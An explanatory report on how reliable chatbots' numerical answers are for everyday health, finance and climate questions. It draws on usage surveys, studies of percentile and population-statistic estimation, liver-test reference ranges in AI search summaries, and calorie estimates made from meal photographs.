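# Wrong numbers from chatbots: risks to users who ask everyday questions about health, money and climate

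## What numbers do people ask chatbots for, and when is an answer wrong?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write an answer piece by piece. People use them for help with essays and computer code, for company, and for small practical questions that involve a number. Is 6,000 steps a day normal? How much can I pay into my pension this year? How many calories are in this curry? Is 35°C unusual for Seattle?

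A chatbot often answers with a single figure. Sometimes the model has used a calculator, a program or a search engine to get it (tool use), and sometimes it has relied only on what it learned in training. Either way, the figure may be wrong. A wrong figure looks much like a right one, and the person asking often has no easy way to check it.

### How many people ask

The available surveys show which topics people ask chatbots about, not how often they ask for numbers, and the most useful surveys cover only the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% use chatbots. One in five adults gets medical advice from them, and one in five gets diet and fitness information. AI-written figures also reach people who don't use chatbots, since 60% of adults read the AI summaries at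 the top of search results.

Other health polls give higher shares. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May, and 29% reported using AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. PBS compared that result with a Pew survey from the previous October, in which only about two in ten got health information from chatbots "at least sometimes". Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Medical advice" is narrower than "health information", and someone who asked once counts under "in the past year" but may not under "sometimes". These polls suggest that between a fifth and a third of US adults take health questions to a chatbot.

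Fewer people ask about money. In a March poll of 1,000 US adults, reported in Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), 25% had used AI for their finances or investing in at least one way, 14% had used it to research financial topics, and 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned. A poll by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones put the figure at 18%. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* explains that this is a share of the people who had sought financial guidance in the past year, who make up three-quarters of adults, so the share of all adults is 13% or 14%. The poll covered only people aged 21 and over (Fortune, 2026). Chatbots, like people, can make the mistake of reporting the result as "18% of Americans", which applies a correct number to the wrong group.

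Company totals are much larger because they cover the whole world and the companies count their own traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, including prices and cost-sharing. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The health and money totals can't be compared directly because one is weekly and the other monthly. Both come from a firm that was launching a product in each field.

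Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 6% were requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27% were about health and 11% about personal finance, or under 2% and under 1% of all conversations. But the study deliberately excluded requests for objective information, so it leaves out most questions like "how many calories are in this?" Demand also varies with the time of year. In a later analysis, Anthropic (2026) found that tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

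There is no usable figure for how many people ask chatbots about climate and weather. Pew's list of chatbot uses has no climate item, and neither do Anthropic's nine categories of guidance. Climate surveys, in turn, lack figures on chatbots. For ecoAmerica's *Trust, Media Habits, and Misperceptions Shape Public Understanding of Climate Change* (2026), pollsters asked 1,037 US adults where they get information on major national issues. The options included television, newspapers, podcasts, talk radio and social media, but not chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) covers eight countries, but its chapter on AI is about whether people expect AI to help or harm the climate, and its executive summary gives no share for chatbots as a source of climate information. Some of the 42% of US adults who search for information with chatbots surely ask about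 heat or emissions, but we can only guess how many.

### Five kinds of question

What counts as a wrong answer depends on what would settle the right one.

Some users ask for **a calculation from inputs they supply**, which anyone with a calculator can check. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published with its finance product, ChatGPT gives about $900 as the total from saving $75 a week for three months. Three months contain 13 weeks, so the total is $975. The $900 figure is right only if every month has four weeks, so the multiplication is correct but the number of weeks is slightly off. Chatbots also make plain arithmetic mistakes, which are harder to spot when the reply shows no working.

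Some users ask for **a figure or rule that an authority has published**, such as the US limits on retirement contributions. These limits change in most years, and people aged 50 or over may contribute more. An answer that gives last year's limit is an outdated figure. An answer that gives this year's limit but doesn't mention age lacks a condition, and it will mislead a 55-year-old even though the number is correct. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is also a published figure, and any value from a few years ago is now too low.

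Some users ask how they compare with other people, as in "Is 6,000 steps normal?" The answer depends on which people they are compared with, known as the reference population. Medical laboratories similarly print a reference range beside a test result, meaning the span of values they treat as normal for a given kind of patient. A haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman can be low for a man. The typical error is to give a figure that is correct for a different group from the user's.

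Some questions ask for **an estimate of something unmeasured**, such as the calories in a curry or the emissions from one passenger's seat on a flight. A tablespoon of oil adds roughly 120 calories, and a description or photograph of the curry probably won't show how many tablespoons went into the pan. The best possible answer is a range, so "687 calories" is falsely precise even if the true value happens to be close.

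Some people ask for the chance of a personal event, such as "How likely am I to have a heart attack?" That question has no answer until someone specifies a period and accounts for factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Leaving out the period can be very misleading. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, if the yearly risk stays the same and one year does not affect the next.

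People's questions often call for more than one kind of number. Answering "Can I afford to retire at 62?" takes a pension rule, a guess at investment returns, a long calculation and the chance of living to 95. If the pension rule is outdated, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

### How big is the miss?

The absolute error is how far the answer is from the true value, in the original units. The relative error is the absolute error as a share of the true value. An error of 150 calories is 25% of a 600-calorie sandwich but about 43% of a 350-calorie bowl of porridge.

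Here are five invented meals with invented chatbot estimates.

| Meal | True calories | Estimate | Miss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porridge | 350 | 500 | +150 | 43% |
| Sandwich | 600 | 450 | −150 | 25% |
| Pasta | 800 | 1,050 | +250 | 31% |
| Curry | 900 | 640 | −260 | 29% |
| Salad | 400 | 420 | +20 | 5% |

Counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, the misses add up to +10 calories, or an average of +2 per meal. This average is the bias, and it is close to zero because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their signs, and here it is 166 calories. The spread is how widely the misses scatter around their average. They range from 260 calories too low to 250 too high.

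Which of these matters depends on the use. The estimates are excellent for somebody who wants a total across all five meals (3,060 calories against a true 3,050), but poor for somebody deciding whether to eat the curry. A person with diabetes who sets an insulin dose by the carbohydrate in each meal also needs each estimate to be accurate, because errors that cancel out over a week can still make a single dose wrong. The opposite pattern is also possible. If every estimate were exactly 100 calories too low, the errors would have no spread, but the total would be 500 calories short. A study that reports only the average signed error can make an unreliable tool look good, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

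A material error is one large enough to change what a sensible person would decide. There is no fixed percentage at which an error becomes material. For example, if a hypothetical benefit stops at an income of $40,000, an answer that puts a household's income at $39,800 when it is really $40,200 is off by only 1%, but it makes the household look eligible when it isn't. The $900 answer that should have been $975 is off by 8% and probably harms no one.

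A second sample conversation on OpenAI's page, in which ChatGPT has access to the user's accounts, contains a more serious error. The user spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between February 1 and May 9, or about $500 a month over 14 weeks. ChatGPT's advice is to cap dining at $450 a month, with expected savings of $150 to $250. The cap would save about $50 a month, or $90 if all the spending had fallen in the three full months. The plan's other spending caps also overstate savings, to varying degrees. Its projected savings total about $705 a month, but its own spending figures support roughly $230 to $340. The plan also recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings, so a user who followed it exactly would have to find at least $160 a month elsewhere. This single example from a product announcement doesn't show how often such errors occur, but the error is material, and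 it occurs in the simplest of the five kinds of question, with all the inputs on the screen.

### Percentiles and the bell curve

A percentile is the share of a population that lies below a given value. Someone at the 24th percentile for steps takes more steps than 24% of people. A percentile has meaning only for a specified population. *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on percentiles, using the 6,000-step question among others.

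One way to turn a value into a percentile is to assume a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Its mean gives the centre and its standard deviation measures the width, and these two numbers describe the curve completely. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. As an invented example, suppose that owners of fitness trackers average 7,000 steps a day and all adults average 5,000, both with a standard deviation of 2,500. A person who walks 6,000 steps is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean for tracker owners, at the 34th percentile, but 0.4 above the mean for all adults, at the 66th. The same step count therefore suggests a lazy person or an active one, depending on the comparison group.

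The bell curve is also the wrong shape for some quantities. Household incomes cluster at the lower end, with a long tail of very high values that pulls the mean above the middle household's income. A bell curve places a household with the mean income at the 50th percentile, but that household has a higher income than well over half of all households.

### Calibration, and what "confident" means

Judging whether a chatbot's probabilities are wrong usually takes many cases. If it gives someone a 20% risk of a heart attack and they don't have one, the 20% may still have been right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Likewise, if a model gives calorie ranges with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the true value. If only five in ten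 do, the ranges are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. Well-calibrated answers can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Most everyday answers don't state a probability, so readers have to judge how certain an answer is from the way it is written. This report calls an answer "confident" if it has a fluent, settled tone, more digits than the question can support, no range, and no question back to the user. The word describes the text and implies nothing about the chatbot's inner state. A confident tone is fine for some answers, such as that six feet is 72 inches, where hedging would only annoy people. It becomes a problem when a chatbot uses the same tone for questions about a meal, a risk or a pension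 rule.

OpenAI's own sensible standard is that financial answers should be "clear about uncertainty, assumptions, and when more information is needed". Its first sample conversation falls short of this. ChatGPT tells the user that "70–80% of extra savings comes from a few categories" before asking anything about their income or spending. It qualifies the claim with "usually" and gives a range, but the range is narrow enough to imply considerable knowledge. ChatGPT cites no source and doesn't indicate whose savings the figure describes.

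## Can a model tell where a person, a household or a day's weather stands in a population?

To rank someone who walks 6,000 steps a day, a model has to choose a comparison group, use information about how much that group walks, and convert the comparison into a percentile. A calculator can do the last step, but a model that answers from memory can get the information about the group only from its training.

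### The 2024 test

The most direct test of the whole task is two and a half years old, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Paruchuri and colleagues, a team at Google, asked language models to rank particular values of twelve real quantities. Four were daily steps, resting heart rate, sleep and minutes of exercise, from 100,000 American users of Fitbit fitness trackers aged 18 to 65. Another four were income, rent, and household spending on electricity and water, from US census data for 2018. The rest were temperature, precipitation, wind speed and humidity, from the 2018 weather-station records of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

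For each quantity, the researchers used the records to pick eleven values at known percentiles: the 1st, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th, and the 99th. They asked each question ten times because a model's answer can vary between attempts. They told the model where the data came from, ruled out code and search engines, and asked for a single number from 0 to 100. The model therefore could not give a range or ask a question in return, though either would often have been a better answer.

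The table shows the mean absolute error in percentile points, so a model that answers 34 when the correct answer is 24 is off by 10. The figures in brackets are the errors when the researchers also gave the model a mean and a standard deviation.

| Model | Health | Finance | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.9 (3.2) | 10.7 (5.5) | 15.2 (4.9) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 10.3 (5.9) | 10.5 (7.6) | 10.5 (7.4) |
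| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 11.5 (10.4) | 11.8 (10.1) | 18.7 (16.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.3 (6.8) | 20.4 (7.6) | 25.7 (7.9) |

Answering "50th" every time would miss these eleven percentiles by 27 points on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error on the weather was close to that, while GPT-4 Turbo's on Fitbit users was much smaller. An error of 5 points is harmless for most purposes, since a person at the 24th percentile who is told "29th" still learns that they walk less than most of the group. An error of 15 points can make a fairly warm day seem like one of the hottest of the year.

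The comparisons between models and between fields are less reliable than the decimal places make them look, because each average covers only four quantities and the errors varied a lot among them. GPT-4 Turbo's 4.9 for health has a standard error of 3.2, and its 15.2 for climate has a standard error of 5.1. We can be fairly confident that the best models of early 2024 typically missed by 5 to 15 points, but much less confident that they were better at health than at money.

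### Why a little help went a long way

Giving the models a mean and a standard deviation reduced the error for every model in every field. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved the most, with its error falling from between 20 and 26 points to between 7 and 8. Its weak arithmetic hadn't changed, so most of its original error must have come from not knowing the populations or being unable to apply what it knew.

Three solved examples generally helped even more, at least for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the model used to compare the two kinds of help. Suppose the prompt includes three examples from the group: about 7,100 steps is the 35th percentile, 8,800 the 55th and 10,600 the 75th. Then 6,000 must rank below the 35th, whatever the model's training data contained about walking. Examples also give some information about the shape of the distribution, which a mean and a standard deviation don't specify. In a separate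 test on textbook curves, the models beat a rule that copies the answer of the nearest example, so they were estimating values between the examples to some extent.

Neither kind of help is realistic for everyday users. People who know the mean and standard deviation of daily steps in their age group can usually tell whether 6,000 is normal without asking a chatbot.

The team also ran a small test in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra could write and run code. Its errors were 6.6 points for health, 8.5 for finance and 8.6 for climate. These errors were smaller than when it answered without code, but slightly larger than when it answered with a mean and standard deviation and no code. A program can evaluate a formula exactly, but the result will be wrong if the numbers entered are wrong.

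The models did worst on lopsided distributions. Given all the parameters of a textbook distribution, Gemini 1.0 Ultra missed by 0.5 points when every value was equally likely and by 2.3 points on the bell curve, but by 28 points on the hardest of the twelve distributions. On long-tailed distributions, the models often gave percentiles that were too high, as if very large values were rarer than they are. A well-off household that gets such an answer will think it ranks higher than it does.

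### Working the examples

The researchers published sample prompts with the means and standard deviations of three of their quantities, so readers can work out some answers by hand.

Daily steps have a mean of 8,367 and a standard deviation of 3,292. A person who walks 6,000 steps a day is 2,367 below the mean, or 0.72 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 24% of values are lower, so the answer is the 24th percentile.

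Household income is harder to place because a bell curve fits it poorly. The sample prompt gives a mean of $66,029 and a standard deviation of $53,616. An income of $70,000 is 0.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 53rd percentile on a bell curve. But the curve also puts 11% of households below zero, which is only 1.23 standard deviations below the mean. Very few households have a negative income, so the curve has too many households there and too few elsewhere.

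The sample prompt describes the income data with a Gumbel distribution instead, a curve with a longer tail on the right. The share of households below an income x is

exp(−exp(−(x − m) / b))

where b sets the width and m marks the peak. The width b is the standard deviation times 0.78, or about $41,800. The peak m is the mean minus 0.577 times b, or about $41,900. For an income of $70,000, the inner fraction is 28,100 / 41,800, or 0.67, and the formula gives 0.60. The household has moved from the 53rd percentile to the 60th without earning another dollar.

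The Gumbel curve still puts about 7% of households below zero. A log-normal curve, another common choice for incomes, allows no negative values, and with the same mean and standard deviation it gives the 67th percentile. Three reasonable curves therefore produce answers up to 14 percentile points apart, a wider gap than the average error of GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.0 Ultra on finance questions. Paruchuri and colleagues are inconsistent about the shape, since they write in their main text that income follows a power law, yet another long-tailed curve. They rightly scored the models against the census records rather than any of these curves. This scoring method also explains why telling Gemini 1.0 Ultra to assume a bell curve made its answers about household income worse, even though it helped on most other quantities.

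Daily temperature across weather stations in the continental United States, in all seasons, has a mean of 10.6°C and a standard deviation of 12.6°C, which makes a day that averages 20°C warmer than about 77% of days. That population mixes January in Minnesota with July in Texas. People who ask whether today is unusually warm don't have such a mix in mind, so the answer is nearly useless to them.

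### Which population?

The question about steps has the same problem. In the paper's example, a user asks where 6,000 steps would rank in "the US population", but the researchers asked the models about people who regularly use Fitbits and are active every day. Only the researchers' question matches the data. The reported errors therefore come from questions that specify the reference population, which real users rarely do.

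Two other studies of Fitbit wearers give some idea of how much a person's rank depends on the comparison group. Both use data from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme in which some participants share data from their trackers. In *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease*, 6,042 people who had linked their own Fitbits took a median of 7,731 steps a day, and the middle half took between 5,867 and 9,827. A person who takes 6,000 steps a day is at roughly the 27th percentile of that group. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* also includes people who received a Fitbit from the programme. Its median was 7,040 steps and the middle half took between 4,880 and 9,520, which puts the same person at roughly the 38th percentile.

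So the same walker is at the 24th, 27th or 38th percentile depending on the comparison group, even though every group consists of Americans who wear the same brand of tracker. That 14-point range is nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's average error on health questions. For this question, at least, the choice of comparison group matters more than the model's accuracy for any one group.

Part of the difference comes from who buys a tracker. People who received a device from All of Us walked less than people who already owned one, and were also poorer and less often white. According to *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset*, 15% of those who received a device had a household income between $10,000 and $25,000, compared with 6% of those who brought their own. Carrier and Navalta (2026), in *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership*, found large differences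 in ownership by gender, race and socioeconomic status among 633,547 participants. *Analysis of Physical Activity Using Wearable Health Technology in US Adults* notes among its limitations that a sample of owners probably does not represent the country and that owners may be more active than other people.

If tracker owners do walk more than other adults, 6,000 steps would rank even higher among all adults. A chatbot that answers "24th percentile" would then be telling a fairly typical person that three-quarters of people walk more. A good answer would name the comparison group and perhaps include a question about the user's age. Answers about income also need a comparison group, because a household income of $70,000 ranks differently among single 25-year-olds than among families of five.

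Paruchuri and colleagues argued that such errors matter because an average user could reasonably ask these questions, and the answers can affect how that person sees the world and, eventually, what they think about important matters of health, finance and climate. They gave this as a reason for doing the research and did not test it on users.

### How much do models know about groups?

A percentile estimate can only be as accurate as the population estimate behind it. If a model has the right spread for Fitbit users' steps but puts their mean 1,000 steps too low, it will place the 6,000-step walker at the 34th percentile instead of the 24th. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of populations separately, by asking for group averages rather than anyone's rank.

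Models have already read most published averages, so the researchers filtered large datasets on randomly chosen conditions to produce statistics that probably nobody had written down. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They produced 178 statistics, a few of which are plain averages with no conditions. Of these, 74 came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that includes physical examinations, 61 from a database of company funding, and 43 from job listings on the website Glassdoor.

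The models had to answer with a probability distribution. For an average weight, a model might choose a bell curve centred on 90 kg with a standard deviation of 4 kg. The standard deviation represents the model's uncertainty about the average, not how much people's weights vary. This format allows separate scoring of the best guess and the stated uncertainty.

Errors in kilograms are hard to compare with errors in dollars, so Renda and colleagues measured the models against small random samples. If individual weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average weight of five people picked at random will typically be about 7 kg off the group's true average. Most of the models had average errors no smaller than those of this crude five-person method, and some did significantly worse.

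The results behind the figure of five differ widely between fields. On the health statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five in 74% of cases, but it beat a sample of thirty in only 38%. On the job listings, it beat five records in 37% of cases and thirty in 9%. On company funding, it beat the sample about half the time, whatever the sample's size, probably because a few enormous companies make the average of even thirty firms unreliable.

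The estimates were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers combined o4-mini's guess with five real records, the result beat the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. A rough idea from a model is better than none, so asking for one is defensible, but the estimate becomes a problem when a chatbot presents it as fact.

A model's stated uncertainty can protect a user if the model is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. In *OpenEstimate* that link was weak overall. It held reasonably well for the health statistics but poorly for company funding and jobs. The models also tended to guess too high. Changing the instructions, the way of asking for the distribution or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

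Five is not a fixed measure of what a language model knows, either. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, asked models to predict facts about individuals in a long-running US household survey from details such as their age, education and family. They then estimated how many real people a conventional statistical program would need to learn from to do equally well. It would need about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for homeownership. These numbers can't be compared directly with the five in *OpenEstimate*, because the task and the method the models were compared against are both different. But the thirtyfold gap between two ordinary economic facts about the same people is a reason not to trust a model on one question just because it did well on a similar one.

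Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) report a harsher result in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They built 169 tasks from ten sets of US data. In their motivating example, a tired 45-year-old woman gives a chatbot her weight and smoking status and asks for her baseline probability of diabetes. A score of 0 meant no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant that the answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data. When the researchers asked directly for probabilities, the best freely downloadable model averaged 41 on questions with one personal characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions with two to five.

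OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the downloadable models, but not well. Plečko and colleagues compared them with a method that gives everybody the overall average. That method scored 46, and if the researchers had used it as the zero point, every model in the study would have scored close to zero. When users type in their age, sex and weight to get a personal figure, the answer looks tailored to them, but the national average might be just as accurate.

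### Newer models, search and code

The closest test of recent models is in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The questions were again about groups, not individual ranks. Each answer had to include a best estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

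The stronger models gave better estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's median error was between 16% and 21% of the true value, depending on how much reasoning it did, and Claude Opus 4.5's was about 23%. GPT-5.2's was 71% with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. Small, cheap models did far worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at around 90%. Across all models, extra reasoning did not consistently help.

The ranges were much too narrow. Depending on the model and setting, only 9% to 44% of them contained the true value. The figure was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 20% for GPT-5.2. It is sensible to ask a chatbot for a range, but users should expect the true value to fall outside it more often than not. The researchers could correct the ranges by widening them several-fold, but they needed a set of questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them, and a person with a single question doesn't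 have one.

The errors were also systematic. On the NHANES questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The models seem to default to a low number when they lack information about how common a condition is. *OpenEstimate* found that guesses tended to be too high, though it tested older models on a different mix of statistics. No simple rule would let a user correct for both tendencies.

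Hobor and colleagues counted a reply as invalid if it didn't contain the three numbers they had asked for. GPT-5.2 gave invalid replies 12% to 17% of the time. Most of the invalid replies in the study were requests for clarification or more information. That is more encouraging than the label "invalid" suggests, because somebody who asks whether 6,000 steps is normal would be well served by being asked which group they want to be compared with.

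The little evidence available does not suggest that web search fixes most of these errors. In a small trial with 25 questions from each dataset, Hobor and colleagues let four models search the web, and answers got worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but with so few questions, this could be chance. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access on eleven tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero again on all eleven.

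These results probably understate how well search works for everyday questions. Both teams asked mostly about narrow groups whose statistics aren't published on any page. A search is then likely to return a figure for a neighbouring group or another year, and a model that uses that figure instead of its own estimate can give a less accurate answer. A question about the median US household income is different, because the Census Bureau publishes the answer. The trials do show that a web search doesn't guarantee a correct answer when the user's group is unusual, or when the model has to guess which group the user means.

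No 2026 study appears to have given current models both search and code and then asked them to rank a person, a household or a day's weather. The 2024 errors can't substitute for such a test, because current models know more and calculate better. With code, they can turn a correct table of incomes or steps into a percentile almost without error. But they must first find the right table, and *OpenEstimate* and the two search trials give little reason to assume that a model will do so unprompted.

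Some developers have tried to build the comparison data into the system. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a system whose data-analysis component uses the user's own tracker records alongside records from a wider population. The model then no longer has to recall population figures, but the user's readings can still mislead. In a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a user had ChatGPT chart a decade of heart-rate data and noticed that his resting heart rate swung sharply whenever he got a new Apple Watch. ChatGPT treated the swings as information about his health. Any percentile it calculated from those readings would also have shifted with each new watch.

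## How reliable are chatbots' figures about health?

People with a health question usually want to know whether a blood test is normal, how many carbohydrates are in their lunch, or how their heart is doing. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of chatbots' food estimates, but most of the evidence on blood tests and fitness trackers comes from single cases that a charity or a journalist happened to notice.

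The best-known statistic about chatbots and health comes from an audit in the medical journal BMJ Open, which found that 49.6% of chatbots' answers were problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Few of the questions were about numbers. The researchers also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that this may have overstated the problem. So 49.6% isn't an error rate for everyday questions, let alone for figures. The audit's findings on tone are more relevant. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two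 of the 250 requests.

### Liver tests and the "normal" range

A liver function test is a group of blood tests that doctors use to diagnose and monitor liver disease. Patients often get the results as a list of numbers with no explanation, so they search online. British Liver Trust (2026), a UK charity, says that in early 2025 it noticed misleading results in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of the search page, for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests".

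The charity gave the details in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report that UK health organisations wrote in May 2025. The first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of its references were American and one was Indian, and the charity warned that the figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten. The report doesn't explain the factor of ten, but a difference in units alone can produce it. American laboratories usually give albumin, a protein made by the liver, in grams per decilitre, and British ones give it in grams per litre, so a normal result of 4.2 in the US would be 42 in the UK.

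Google was still showing summaries of this kind in January 2026, when the Guardian reported that they did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google then removed the AI Overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced summaries, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that those summaries were also gone when TechCrunch tried the searches some hours later, although Google still offered to send the question to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Removing summaries one phrase at a time is a weak fix, since people can word the question in many other ways or ask a different chatbot.

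A Google spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charity's complaint, because a reference range copied accurately from a good website can still mislead readers.

The simplest problem with a normal range found through a search is that it may apply to other people. Suppose a laboratory treats liver enzyme levels of up to 50 as normal for men and up to 35 for women (invented figures). A woman with a level of 45 who finds "normal: up to 50" will think she is fine. Google can't determine the user's sex from the search, but the laboratory usually knows it. The range the laboratory prints beside a result also fits its own equipment and units, so it is nearly always a better guide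 than one from a search.

Even the right range doesn't separate healthy people from ill ones. Laboratories commonly set a range to cover 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any single test. If six tests were independent, the chance that a healthy person has at least one result outside the range would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Liver test results tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is lower, but it is still common for healthy people to have a result outside the range. According to the Patient Information Forum's report, 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver, and a list of ranges without any explanation will worry some of them needlessly.

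False reassurance is more dangerous than false alarm, because someone who is wrongly reassured may skip a follow-up appointment, while someone who is wrongly worried will probably see a doctor and find out. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and many have no symptoms until a late stage. The charity's communications director told the Guardian that the AI Overviews included no warning of this, and that showing the tests in bold made it easy to miss that the numbers might not be for the reader's own test.

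None of these accounts identifies a patient who did skip one, and nobody has published a count of how often AI summaries get reference ranges wrong. In a survey of Patient Information Forum members, 49% had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in AI Overviews. That figure counts members who had ever noticed an error, so it doesn't show how many summaries contain one. The charity, now called Liver UK (2026), is still campaigning on the issue and signed an open letter in November asking the UK government for safety standards.

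### Calories from a photograph

Researchers can measure errors about food much more precisely, because they can weigh it. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, used photographs from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia, where volunteers ate breakfasts, lunches and dinners from a laboratory kitchen. Staff weighed every item before and after each meal, and dietitians calculated the nutrients. In October 2026, Li showed photographs of 802 of these meals to eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and asked how much energy the person had eaten.

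In one version of the test, the model received only a photograph of the full tray, which is what most people would send. In another, it also received a photograph of the tray after the meal. The table gives the average size of the error per meal as a share of the average meal, then two results for whole days with both photographs.

| Model | Meal error, one photo | Meal error, two photos | Average daily error | Range for about 95% of single days |
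|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9% | 16.7% | −0.5% | −28% to +27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9% | 18.2% | +4.5% | −25% to +34% |
| GPT-6 astra | 27.6% | 19.0% | +7.6% | −27% to +42% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 26.9% | 19.5% | +3.4% | −31% to +38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 20.5% | +12.0% | −25% to +49% |
| GPT-6 luna | 23.9% | 21.0% | −4.3% | −38% to +30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2% | 21.8% | −0.6% | −41% to +40% |
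| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7% | 24.9% | −12.0% | −53% to +29% |

With two photographs, the models' calorie estimates were off by about 17% to 25%, or very roughly 115 to 170 calories a meal. With one, they were off by 22% to 30%. Paying for a bigger model didn't reliably help, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Gemini 4 Argon. Asking for more reasoning noticeably improved only Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates.

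Before the two-photo test, Li set two limits for errors in daily totals. The average error had to be within 10%, and about 95% of single days had to be within 30%. Five models met the first limit. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the second, and so narrowly that its true range could well be wider than 30%. Li chose these limits for the study, and they aren't clinical standards. On a day when someone eats 2,000 calories, the most accurate model could put the total anywhere from 1,440 to 2,540. People trying to lose weight often aim to eat about 500 calories a day less than they burn, so an ordinary error can hide the whole deficit or make it look as if there is one when there isn't.

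Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates of the calories volunteers ate, each made from a single photograph, were off by only 1 calorie per meal on average, but that was luck. The model underestimated the food on the tray by an average of 104 calories, and the volunteers left an average of 103 calories uneaten. For people who always finish their food, its estimates would probably be about 100 calories too low per meal.

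All eight models overestimated intake on days when people ate little and underestimated it on days when they ate a lot, as if pulling every answer towards a typical meal. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, found the same pattern without photographs, so the difficulty of judging portion size from above may not explain it. They asked seven freely downloadable models for the energy in 168 foods, stating the exact weight each time. They tested each food at nine weights, from a quarter of a standard portion to four times as much.

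Doubling a food's weight doubles its energy, but the four worst models' estimates rose by much less. They were about right for a standard portion, but they overestimated a quarter portion by 47% to 130% and underestimated a quadruple portion by 20% to 34%. If a standard portion has 200 calories, those models would put a quarter portion, which has 50, at between 74 and 115, and a quadruple portion, which has 800, at between 528 and 640. Riccio and colleagues describe the effect with an exponent. In three of the four models, the estimate grew roughly as the weight to the power of 0.7, so doubling the food multiplied the estimate by about 2^0.7, or 1.62.

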